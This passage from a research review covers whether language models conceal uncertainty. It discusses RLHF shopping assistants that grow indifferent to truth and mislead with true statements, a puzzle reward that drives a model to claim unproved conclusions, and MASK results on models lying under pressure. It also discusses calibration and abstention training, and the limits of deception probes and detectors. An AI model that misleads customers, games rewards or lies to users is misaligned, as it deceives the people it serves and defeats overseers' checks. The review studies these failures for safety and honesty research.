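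Counting hedge words would have given the opposite impression. According to a language model that judged the replies, "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some", rose by 26.8%. The size of the increase is uncertain, because people who looked for weasel words in a separate set of replies agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. In one example, a customer required a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. A $302 model had one, but the prompt did not specify the filter type of a $268 model. The trained assistant recommended the $268 model, saying it "may meet your requirement". The "may" is accurate, but the customer can't tell from it that the filter type was missing from the prompt.

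### Indifference and lying

The study takes its title from *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. One of Frankfurt's examples is Fania Pascal, who, after an operation, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein objected that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Pascal wasn't lying, as she would have been if she had felt well. As Frankfurt reads Wittgenstein's complaint, she was making a claim without caring whether it was accurate. A liar has to believe that a statement is false, whereas a bullshitter makes one without relying on any belief about whether it is true.

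Liang and colleagues turn this into the **Bullshit Index**:

Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true, p, and its claim, y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. For a yes-or-no claim,

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average belief behind the model's positive claims, μ₀ the average behind its negative claims, s the standard deviation of its beliefs and q the share of positive claims. The table applies this to four imaginary sellers who hold the same beliefs about whether four products have a feature.

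| Product | Belief that it has the feature | Honest seller | Seller who always lies | Indifferent seller | Optimistic seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B | 0.9 | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | 0.1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 0.1 | no | yes | no | no |
| **r** | | **1** | **−1** | **0** | **0.58** |
| **Index** | | **0** | **0** | **1** | **0.42** |

For the optimistic seller, μ₁ is 0.633, μ₀ is 0.1, s is 0.4 and q is 0.75, so r = 0.58. The seller who always lies has an index of 0, like the honest one, because a seller has to track the truth closely to lie about everything. The two differ in the sign of r, which is negative for the liar.

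On the original 1,200 scenarios, the index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), meaning that the model's claims had become less closely tied to its measured beliefs.

That rules out systematic lying as the main change, but not selective lying. A strongly negative r would require an assistant to deny features it believed were present, which wouldn't help it sell products. More plausibly, a lying assistant would tell the truth about products that have the feature and lie about those that don't. It would then answer "yes" about every product, so r couldn't be calculated. With a few random denials, r would be close to 0 and the index close to 1. The index therefore can't distinguish indifference to the truth from selective lying.

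It also misses **paltering**, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a seller who praises a vacuum cleaner's price but doesn't mention its filter says nothing that contradicts what they believe. In the shopping scenarios, paltering rose by 57.8% after training. It was also associated with a larger loss to the customer, 0.89 points on the purchase score after training compared with 0.49 before.

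High values of the index can also come from the choice of test cases. On another set of scenarios, GPT-4o had an index of 0.987 and GPT-4o mini 0.952. Liang and colleagues included only scenarios where the prompt stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risk. They then asked whether the model believed the drawback and whether its reply disclosed it. A model that believed every stated drawback would have almost the same belief each time, so there would be little variation in belief for its claims to follow.

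### Whether the model became confused

Liang and colleagues write that the model does not so much become confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it". If they are right, the model has learned suppression, but the rise in the index doesn't establish this by itself. If the model's beliefs were perfectly accurate both before and after training, the index calculated from the rows of the results table where the feature was present or absent would rise from 0.24 to 0.60, so a change in claims alone could produce an increase of this size. But the index would also rise if training had scrambled the model's beliefs and left its claims unchanged.

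Liang and colleagues don't report how often the measured beliefs matched the product information before and after training, a comparison that would separate these possibilities. They show that the trained model asserted features far more often than before, especially when its measured belief was low. In those cases it leaned towards "no" when asked directly about a feature but still told the customer that the product had it. This is good evidence that the model wasn't completely confused, because it could still use the information in at least one kind of answer.

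The measure of belief is also an output, like P(True), so the same training can change it. The researchers asked the model whether a product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and took the probability of the first token of its reply. If training made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question about a product, its measured belief would rise along with its claims, and the index would understate the gap between its claims and what its hidden states contain. Preference training can also make token probabilities more extreme, which can change a correlation even when their order stays the same.

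For a study of concealed uncertainty, the most serious problem is that the belief question had no "not specified" option. A belief of 0.5 might mean that the model registered the missing entry, or that it had misread the prompt and was guessing. Admissions of not knowing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model still registered that the information was missing. Asking it directly whether the prompt specified the feature would have measured this, as would a probe trained to detect missing entries.

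Still, the model more likely kept the information than lost it. The answer was in the prompt, and training on 10,000 comparisons of sales conversations is unlikely to destroy the model's ability to read it. Du and colleagues' finding that a truthfulness direction survives post-training also supports this. However, *RLHS* reports that assistants trained on immediate feedback also did worse than before on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, even though their training had covered only shopping. They may have carried over a habit of giving pleasing answers or lost some knowledge.

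Even if the model kept the information, this uncertainty differs from what most probes in earlier sections detect. The assistant had to report that an entry was missing from its prompt, not estimate whether its own answer was likely to be wrong. Training could suppress one kind of report without affecting the other.

### Other models and other rewards

Later work finds a much smaller effect in the same direction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write pitches for real products. Simulated buyers chose between two pitches, and the researchers trained each model to imitate the winning pitches. Pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 2.4% for Llama. With a second method, which also trained the models to predict the buyers' thoughts, the rates were 1.3% for Qwen and 2.6% for Llama.

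Differences in task and training could explain the smaller effect. A model that writes a pitch can choose which features to mention, while the shopping assistant had to answer a question about one that might be missing. El and Zou also trained on winning examples without a reward model. The large increases in *Machine Bullshit* may therefore be specific to its scenarios, and its trained models are small and were already old by 2026. El and Zou did not measure belief, so their study can't show whether their models knew their claims were false.

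Incentives in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result doesn't establish strategic concealment, because following an instruction to serve an institution is different from withholding information to pursue the model's own goal.

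No published study appears to have repeated the shopping experiment with a probe. The closest is *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which used logic puzzles and a different reward. Qwen2.5 3B had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for answering yes, even without a valid proof. It received a reward for answering no only if it also gave a correct list of everything that did follow.

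Before this training, the model's lists were correct 77% of the time. In one run, a correct list earned a reward of 0.466, so the honest answer was worth about 0.36 on average (0.77 × 0.466), while an unproved "it follows" earned 0.6. After 20 training steps, the model answered honestly on 59% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow, and after 40 steps it answered honestly on none of them.

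Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe before this training to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. When they applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed, it still separated the puzzles with AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, so with its original threshold the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion did not follow, in agreement with the models' false answers. A researcher who looked only at those classifications would have concluded that the models had come to believe their answers.

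The surviving ranking supports learned suppression, but it is uncertain what the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe fitted only where a model is expected to answer truthfully can't distinguish the truth from the answer the task calls for. The model in the puzzle experiment usually gave the right answer before training, so its probe may partly measure the answer the model is about to give. This would explain why the scores moved with the false answers.

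The output scores might also preserve the ranking. A model can answer "it follows" every time and still give that answer a smaller margin over the alternative when it is false, as Qwen3-0.6B did when it answered "yes" to every logic question. Comparing the probe with this margin in the collapsed models would show whether their hidden states retained any information that their output scores had lost.

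## Training models to report the uncertainty they hold

If a model's hidden states contain a good uncertainty signal and the model just isn't reporting it, a modest amount of training should be enough to produce honest reports. A lower calibration error wouldn't confirm this, because a model can achieve it by stating its average accuracy every time. Better evidence would be stated confidence that separates correct from incorrect answers better than it did before training, including on new tasks. Even then, the model may have learned a new rule about questions, such as stating low confidence on chemistry, instead of learning to use a signal it already had.

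### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a reward of −(q − c)², the model can expect

−[ p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² ] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is highest when q = p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.27 for stating 95%.

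Used alone, this reward has a loophole. The term p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0, so a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If a model states its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

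A logarithmic penalty also makes the true probability of being correct, p, the best confidence to state, but a model can still do better by answering wrongly on purpose. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher because it earns zero.

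The derivation does not specify where the model's estimate of p comes from. A model that can use only the topic of a question gets the highest reward by stating its accuracy on that topic. Any information that improves the estimate increases the reward, whether it comes from a signal the model already has or from a rule it learns during training.

### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

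Damani and colleagues used this reward to train the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence rating. The table compares the trained model with the base model and with a model rewarded only for correct answers. The new tasks are six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

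| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of the benefit came from calibration. The Brier score was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the calibration reward, but a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.24.

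The training reward affected calibration more than analysing uncertainty did. When the researchers prompted the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

A rule specific to HotpotQA, such as stating low confidence when a paragraph is missing, can't explain why the AUROC held up on new tasks. It is less clear whether the model learned to use an existing signal. A linear probe on the final layer of the ordinarily trained model had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. The average probability of that model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 there, slightly better than the trained ratings, but only 0.60 on the new tasks.

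Other results are weaker. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths, AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.67 on maths problems but only from 0.52 to 0.60 on other tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3 8B. The calibration reward reduced ECE to 0.100, from 0.376 under the ordinary reward, but raised AUROC only from 0.523 to 0.596. Their model mainly learned to state lower confidence.

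On new tasks, the trained model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to lists of answers, each with its own confidence. If only one answer can be right, the model earns a further reward for correct formatting only when its confidences total at most 100%. In one medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each.

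### Training models to abstain

A model can also report uncertainty by declining to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* tests whether prompts can get models to do this. The researchers gave 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, questions from school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. In the prompt, they set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, let the model abstain without penalty, and asked it to maximise its expected score.

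The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and raising the penalty made little difference. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses an average of 9.1 points per question, when it could lose nothing by never answering. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still not often enough.

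Reinforced Hesitation, the method the researchers propose, uses the earlier scoring rule as the training reward, so a wrong answer loses λ points. They first trained Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With λ at 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With λ at 20, it stopped answering altogether.

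The effect was milder for Qwen3.5 4B on competition maths. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of the total, while abstentions rose from near zero to 34%. If training left the model's mathematical ability unchanged, it withheld about 76% of the answers it would have got wrong and 29% of those it would have got right. With λ at 1, it withheld about 45% of the wrong answers and only 1% of the right ones. Abstention therefore did separate right answers from wrong ones. (Calibration doesn't apply here, because the model states no probability.)

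On knights and knaves puzzles, the λ = 1 model's decision to abstain must have depended partly on how each attempt went, or partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the question each time the model abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. A fixed rule about the question would have produced the same abstention every time. A rule based on puzzle complexity could still explain much of the result.

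Transfer has been tested only within medicine, where a model trained on one set of questions showed a similar trade-off on another. The researchers also trained a single model on several penalties and stated the current one in the prompt, but the model responded only weakly to it. A model that had learned to estimate its probability of being right and compare it with the threshold for abstaining should have adapted more easily.

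### Teaching confidence from graded answers

Cacioli tried to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B by fine-tuning it on how often its own answers were correct. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers to a question set its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and the model learned to give its most common answer with that confidence.

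The pre-registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. Its AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, an unplanned change. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a version trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement. Accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points lower than before training.

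This training improved discrimination but left calibration poor. The model gave a confidence of 5% for about half of the questions and 95% for nearly all the rest, but its accuracy was 22.3% in the first group and 77.1% in the second. The expected calibration error was therefore about 0.18.

There is little evidence of transfer. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is an implausible gain from 2,000 trivia questions. The comparison is unreliable because the format of the answers had changed and Cacioli had to use different software to read them. The targets also depended on how often the model got a question right, so the model could learn to recognise questions it tends to get wrong without learning to judge a particular answer.

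### Teaching confidence from a probe

A more direct test uses a probe's output as the training target. Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) applies this to eight instruct models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their stated confidence averaged 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of them had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.88. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning a small set of added weights brought the discrimination of stated confidence to 91% to 115% of the probe's. In a model with about 70 billion parameters, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap.

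The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. Good calibration also required Platt scaling, which gave an ECE of 0.042. Some results, including those for the largest models, come from the probabilities of the possible confidence ratings, which a user who sees only the rating would not have.

Cacioli now calls readout failure a routing problem. Patching hidden states at the token where the model states its confidence worked in about 90% of cases in each direction and left 83% of the answers unchanged, which shows that confidence can change separately from the answer. It is still unclear whether training repaired an existing route or built a new one. Some trained models also ranked answers better than the probe did, so they must have learned more than how to reproduce the probe's output.

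Xi and colleagues compared a probe with other sources of training targets. They sampled 20 responses from Qwen3-14B to each trivia question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score. For example, the stated confidence in the wrong answer "York" changed from 85 to 66. They left the reasoning and the answer unchanged, filtered out responses whose wording clashed with the new number, and fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of the rest. In the table, "other facts" is the average across three other sets of factual questions.

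| Source of stated confidence | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, other facts | AUROC, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original ratings, rescaled using trivia | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the share of samples that were correct | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
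| Trained on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Rescaling worked very well on trivia but poorly elsewhere, and it couldn't improve the ranking. Training on the probe's scores improved both calibration and discrimination, and much of the gain carried over to other facts. The same fine-tuning without the replaced numbers left expected calibration error (ECE) on other facts at 0.522.

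The most informative comparison is with the share of correct samples. That share was a more accurate estimate than the probe's of the model's chance of answering each training question correctly, but training on it gave a worse result. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking from one set of targets with the numerical values from the other. The probe's ranking with the sample shares' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on other facts, while the sample shares' ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233.

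They suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because its hidden states already contain the necessary information. The share of correct samples also reflects differences between questions that the hidden states don't encode, so the model can only memorise those differences. This is good evidence that training can connect an existing signal to stated confidence.

That signal depends mostly on the question. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked them with an AUROC of only 0.65. Replacing the probe's score for each answer with an average for the question did not worsen the results (last row of the table). The trained model had learned to report whether it was likely to answer the question correctly, more than whether a particular answer was right.

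A probe isn't essential either. Xi and colleagues also tested ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the final rating with a squared-error loss on graded answers. It had a higher AUROC (0.815) on other facts, though its ECE was slightly worse. About a fifth of its responses included a confidence figure in the reasoning, and in 28% of these, that figure differed from the final rating by more than 20 points. With the probe's targets, only 0.1% differed that much, because Xi and colleagues had changed both figures together.

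### Improving the estimate without changing the words

Two other methods use internal signals but don't teach the model to state its confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained one probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce that probe's scores using only hidden states from before the answer. The table shows average AUROCs for five instruct models.

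| Subject | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Calibration also improved. The predictor transferred to new datasets in the same subject but performed much worse across subjects. The language model itself did not change, and the ordinary probe and the distilled predictor used the same hidden states from before the answer, so the gain came from better training targets.

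Kale also reports that the distilled predictor did better than the ordinary probe with only 25 training examples. But the probe that supplied its targets had learned from the full training set, so the method as a whole still needed many graded answers.

Xu and colleagues used a second language model, the estimator, to predict from an answer and its reasoning whether the answer was correct. They rewarded the first model for correct answers and subtracted the estimator's squared error from the reward, so that the first model would learn to write responses whose correctness was easier to judge. They then retrained the estimator on the new responses.

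On HotpotQA, this raised the estimator's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.800, while ECE rose slightly from 0.087 to 0.107. On new tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.724 to 0.738, but ECE fell from 0.184 to 0.146. These scores are for the estimator, since the first model doesn't state any confidence. The first model may have learned to leave clues in its reasoning that a trained reader can use but an ordinary user might not notice.

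Xu and colleagues also argue that hidden states contain richer information than the ratings of a model trained with the calibration reward. Their estimator ranked answers much better than those ratings did, but they had fine-tuned all of its weights on graded answers, so this result doesn't show that the first model's hidden states already contained the same information.

### An existing signal or a new rule

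Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. They fine-tuned ten models, together with a linear probe, to make this prediction before answering multiple-choice questions. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option, and also measured how concentrated its probabilities are:

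consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the 97% option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

On new medical topics, Qwen3.5 9B's trained predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high predictions for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, the predictions tracked consistency again.

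The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and transferred between subjects. Tracking accuracy came later, worked only on questions similar to those in training, and largely disappeared when the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network, where consistency could still be tracked. The simplest explanation is that the models quickly learned to use an existing signal of how settled their answer was, then learned rules about which familiar questions they get wrong. But the predictions came from the probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would learn to express them in words the same way.

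*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that training can bring a model's reported confidence closer to the uncertainty it holds. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it, using only those two labels. The model's stated confidence then followed its uncertainty over the answer options more closely, even though the training had not asked for confidence ratings. This suggests that both tasks draw on a shared uncertainty signal, since a rule for choosing between two actions would not obviously carry over to a numerical rating. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) ties training to existing signals more directly. Its method discourages fine-tuning from changing hidden states outside directions associated with ambiguity,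 and improves calibration mainly by reducing overconfidence.

A signal based on consistency can't expose an error the model makes every time. Xi and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions and showed it each test question with the options in four different orders. Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 0.085 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.854. But when the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, its stated confidence stayed high. The probe gave those answers an average score of 0.67, so the model had learned from targets with the same mistake.

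## What the gap means for detecting deliberate dishonesty

A model that learns to state its uncertainty through training may have been unable to do so before, or it may have been able to but tended not to. Only in the second case could it have been concealing its uncertainty, and even then the omission might have been a habit with no purpose behind it.

### What strategic concealment requires

Showing that a model strategically conceals uncertainty requires three findings beyond a gap between a probe and the model's stated confidence. First, the model must be able to report its uncertainty. A researcher can check this by looking for a prompt or scoring rule under which stated confidence ranks answers about as well as the probe does. Second, the model must withhold the uncertainty selectively, because one that gives every answer 95 out of 100 in every setting is more likely to have a fixed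 habit. Third, the withholding must change with what the model stands to gain or with who will read the answer.

Sarfati and colleagues' news forecaster could report its uncertainty, but its overconfidence lowered its reward. If the overconfidence were strategic, we would expect it to have raised the reward.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, calls overconfidence strategic when it serves a goal by making the output more persuasive. It also describes strategic underconfidence, which could help a model avoid commitment or accountability. A test that measures only inflated confidence would miss strategic underconfidence.

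A change in behaviour can fit an incentive and still be a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably following a learned routine rather than trying to change what the owner believes. By the same reasoning, a model that overstates its confidence to mislead a reader should stop when the reader can't be misled.

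### Whether a model can believe or lie

Lying is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false so that someone else will accept it. If models have no beliefs, they can't lie in this sense, and talk of concealment is at best a metaphor.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) takes this view, arguing that models have no beliefs or intentions and that their confident inventions come from training that rewards satisfied users and is indifferent to truth. The argument is conceptual and overstates the indifference, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested could often pick out the right answer. But the harm it describes doesn't depend on models having beliefs. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers, gets 35 right, and words all 50 as plain fact. Its internal confidence is calibrated, yet a user who trusts the wording will be misled by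 15 of the answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think that models may well have beliefs but doubt that existing probes measure them. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for the larger LLaMA 30B. On statements of scientific fact, it was 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. The classifier had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, perhaps "true and contains no negation".

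Better training data might fix that fault, but an accurate probe could still fail to measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts, because he buys shares on his original advice. Following earlier work by Harding, they propose that a pattern in the hidden states represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can be wrong.

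These conditions also apply to uncertainty. When Kumaran and colleagues moved the hidden state between answers, the rating changed, so the state carried confidence information that the model used. A probe that predicts errors at tokens where steering has no effect meets only the information condition.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether language models keep track of truth is an empirical question, because doing so may help them predict words. They are replying to some sceptics who argue that a system trained to predict the next word can't keep track of truth at all. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related objection, that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

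Smith and colleagues take a functional view of belief, which avoids the question of what a belief is made of. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. This works for animals because their motives are fairly clear, so an observer can infer beliefs from actions. But a model's motives are uncertain, its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt, and in conversation it has few actions apart from its words.

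Software agents provide more evidence because researchers can compare what they say with what they do. If an agent tells its user that a function certainly works, then runs extra checks on only that function, the checks suggest a doubt it did not report. The inconsistency alone would not make this behavior strategic, just as it did not for the Qwen models that stated high confidence and then passed. But the functional view lets researchers test for concealment without first settling whether a model believes anything in the human sense.

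### How many flagged answers would be deliberate

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are ordinary overconfident errors and 10 are deliberate concealments of uncertainty. A detector based on the internal uncertainty signal flags 70% of each group, because in both groups the model internally represents a high chance of error but the text expresses high confidence. The detector flags 1,400 ordinary errors and 7 concealments, so only about 0.5% of the flagged answers are deliberate concealments.

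A more sensitive detector would not help. If it flagged all 2,010 answers, the share would still be 0.5%. What matters is how much more often it flags concealments than ordinary errors:

deliberate flags / ordinary flags = (10 / 2,000) × (share of concealments flagged / share of ordinary errors flagged)

For half the flagged answers to be deliberate concealments, the detector would have to flag concealments at 200 times the rate of ordinary errors. For example, it could catch 70% of the concealments and only 0.35% of the errors, which would give seven of each. This assumes no false alarms among the other 7,990 answers. If the detector flagged 70% of both concealments and errors, plus 5% of those other answers, only about 0.4% of the flagged answers would be deliberate concealments.

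Nobody knows how common deliberate concealment is, and the result depends heavily on it. If there were 500 concealments instead of 10, a fifth of the flagged answers would be deliberate concealments. The 1,400 flagged errors are still worth catching for anyone who wants accurate answers, but they can't serve as evidence that the model is dishonest.

### Probes for deception

Researchers train a probe for uncertainty on answers marked right or wrong, and a probe for deception on responses marked honest or deceptive. Ideally, the deception probe would detect when a model knowingly misleads someone, even if the answer turns out to be correct, and would not flag a sincere mistake, however confident.

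In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted a probe of this kind to hidden states from pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the probe's threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2%.

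If those rates held for the 10,000 answers, the corrected probe would flag about 7 of the 10 concealments and 100 of the other answers, so about 7% of the flagged answers would be deliberate concealments, or 9% at the original detection rate of 96%. Either is far better than 0.5%, and a person could read 107 answers. But in Cooney and colleagues' version, the 1% comes from replies to everyday instructions, and overconfident errors might trigger the probe more often. If it flagged 5% of the 2,000 errors, the deliberate share would fall to about 4%.

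A probe trained on lies also might not respond to withheld uncertainty. A model that reports 95% confidence when its internal estimate is 60% makes a false statement about itself, but a model that answers "Glasgow" without mentioning its doubt does not, and its answer may be correct.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested a similar case, in which statements are misleading but not false. For example, a model asked which industry the chip company Broadcom operates in could reply that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. Berger trained probes on true and false statements for three models and tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest, a false and a misleading reply. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of the false replies but only 47% to 57% of the misleading ones, along with 18% to 28% of the honest ones. Probes trained on short dialogues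 flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading replies and fewer of the honest ones. Berger wrote the replies in advance, so the experiment measures how well the probes detect misleading text, not a model's own decision to mislead.

One probe may not detect every kind of deception, much as probes for errors transfer poorly between tasks. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular kinds of deception and found that a probe was among the three best at detecting its own kind in only 8 of 16 cases. Several kinds were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

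### Neutral and pressured answers

Researchers can look for deception in a model's behaviour without access to its hidden states. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared models' answers under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking it to write publicity material. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no propositions.

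The benchmark treats the model's neutral answers as its belief if they agree with each other. If the model's answer under pressure contradicts that belief, the benchmark counts it as a lie, even if the belief was mistaken. This separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure counts as inaccurate but honest.

Lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, training with more computing power tended to go with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). Ren and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a follow-up prompt that removed the pressure and asked whether its previous reply had been honest. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

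This benchmark comes close to testing whether a model's statements change with incentives, but its design largely leaves out uncertainty. When a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark classifies it as having no belief and never counts its answer under pressure as a lie. A model that is 60% sure of something and claims certainty under pressure would usually fall into this group, or pass as honest because its answer hadn't changed. Ren and colleagues also chose to measure false statements but not omissions.

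### The shortage of known cases

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to research on deception detectors is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Without them, a researcher can't measure how many real cases a detector catches. They say nobody can yet check whether detectors trained on simpler examples work on real deception, but they don't claim that these detectors will fail.

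MASK shows how hard it can be to tell deliberate dishonesty from role-play. One prompt casts the model as a secret agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a ramrod-straight posture. A model that adds stage directions is probably writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

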